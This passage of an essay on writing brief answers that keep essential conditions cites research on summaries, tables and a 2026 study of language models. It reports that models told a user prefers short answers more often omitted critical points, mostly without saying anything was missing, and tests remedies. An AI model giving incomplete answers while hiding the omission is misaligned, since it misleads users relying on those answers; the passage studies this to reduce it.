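Some of these problems come from where writers put the conditions. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes plain-language summaries for the public. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* examined 4,360 of them and found no conclusive message in 80%. Bralić, Mijatović and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Conclusiveness, readability and textual characteristics of plain language summaries* that 8.4% of Cochrane's summaries were conclusive, compared with 17.8% of those from two organisations outside medicine. The evidence is often inconclusive, so some of these summaries are right not to give a firm answer, but they give little help to a reader who wants to know whether a treatment works.

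For *Comparison of blogshots with plain language summaries of Cochrane systematic reviews*, Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020) held focus groups in Croatia with 20 students, doctors and patients. The participants favoured brief, explicit summaries with fewer numbers. They also thought that patients stop searching once they find a concrete answer, even a wrong one. A trial with 238 other people compared a summary of at most three bullet points with one of up to 500 words. Neither was more popular overall, though patients leaned more towards the short version than students did.

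If readers really do stop at the first concrete answer, "answer first, conditions after" has a weakness, because many people won't reach the conditions. The fix is the one proposed earlier, to put the most important ones in the same sentence as the answer:

> No: in the US in 2024, immigrants were in prison at less than half the rate of people born there.

This format strikes the best balance between length and information. It takes 20 words, eight more than the short verdict, and gives the country, the year, the measure and the rough size of the difference. (The combined immigrant rate is less than half of 1,195 because people without legal status make up under four fifths of immigrants that age.) It leaves out the age range and the split by legal status, which can follow in the next sentence.

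Evidence from science journalism suggests that qualifying a claim doesn't make it too dull to pass on. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, 63% of press releases that added a caveat to a causal claim led to news coverage, compared with 47% of those that didn't, though the caveats may not have caused the difference.

### A small table, or detail on request

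On a screen, a table can hold several populations without repeating the conditions for each figure, because the heading states them once.

| In prison per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 54, US, 2024 | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| People born in the US | 1,195 |
| Immigrants without legal status | 674 (356 without immigration detention) |
| Legal immigrants | 303 |

The best evidence for this format comes from medical *fact boxes*, small tables that list a treatment's benefits and harms. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 people in the UK the same information either as a fact box or as text. Those who saw the table understood the information better by 0.39 standard deviations, which means a random table reader would outscore a random text reader about 61% of the time. After six weeks, the table's advantage in recall was only 0.12 standard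 deviations, or about 53% of the time. The table helped people at every level of education and numerical skill, and it made no difference to trust.

Other studies are less encouraging. The review *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* found three comparisons of tables with text. In one, 85% of answers were correct with the table and 72% with the text, but in the other two the results were about equal. The review also found that people generally understood displays better when they contained less information. A table with three rows is therefore a good idea, but one that lists every group, year and measure would be as hard to follow as the text it replaced.

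Assistants can also keep the first answer short and let people ask for more. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) recommends this as the default for language models because shorter answers use less energy. It acknowledges that this suits simple factual questions better than decisions that need an explanation.

People can't ask about something they don't know is missing, and "Would you like more detail?" gives them no reason to say yes. "About half the rate for people without legal status comes from immigration detention. Shall I explain?" includes the most important point, so even someone who declines learns it. The assistant can leave the Texas arrests for a follow-up because they only confirm the main answer, but any condition that would change the answer belongs in the first reply.

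### When someone wants one sentence

Some users want very short answers. The Washington Post's test limited models to 30 words, and someone who asks a voice assistant about crime while cooking is unlikely to want three paragraphs. At 150 words a minute, the 20-word sentence takes 8 seconds to say and the 198-word answer takes about 79 seconds. A listener also can't skim the answer, see a table or follow a link.

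The nearest evidence on what models omit under such limits is *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), which tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as money, health and safety. When an assistant's stored notes on a user included "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers that omitted a critical point rose for every model, including from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. In 78–96% of these cases, the answer gave the user no indication that something was missing.

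Cahyono also tried two remedies on a harder version, in which the notes also described the user as anxious and the user asked the assistant to keep it simple. One was an instruction never to leave out anything that could change the user's decision, and to say so if details were missing. The other made the model first list one to three essential points without seeing the notes, then write a simple answer that included those points. The table shows the percentage of answers that still missed a critical point.

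| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Essential points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction mostly added an acknowledgment that something had been left out, while listing the points first restored more of the missing points. All five models are inexpensive, other language models did the grading, and none of the questions was about disputed statistics. But the method should also work for such questions, because the rule for choosing conditions produces that kind of list.

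A list of essential points would have improved the 60-word answer about crime. The answer's last sentence explains that the figures count prisoners, which the first sentence has already made fairly clear. The list would have included immigration detention instead. Replacing the last sentence with "Leaving out immigration detention lowers the rate for people without legal status to 356" makes the answer only three words longer and corrects its most misleading comparison.

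An answer can fit into one sentence even if it reverses depending on the measure used. For sexual offences in Britain, an assistant could reply: "In England and Wales in 2024–25, non-citizens were about 12% of residents, received 15% of convictions and cautions for sexual offences, and made up 10% of prisoners held for them." This sentence is 30 words long, though it would be hard to follow by ear.

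Questions about public money are harder to answer briefly. If an American demands one sentence on whether immigrants cost taxpayers money, no yes or no answer holds under every reasonable method. The assistant should use its one sentence to name the choice of method that decides the answer: "Over the past thirty years, immigrants in the US probably paid in more than they cost, unless you count both their US-born children and an equal share of costs like defence."
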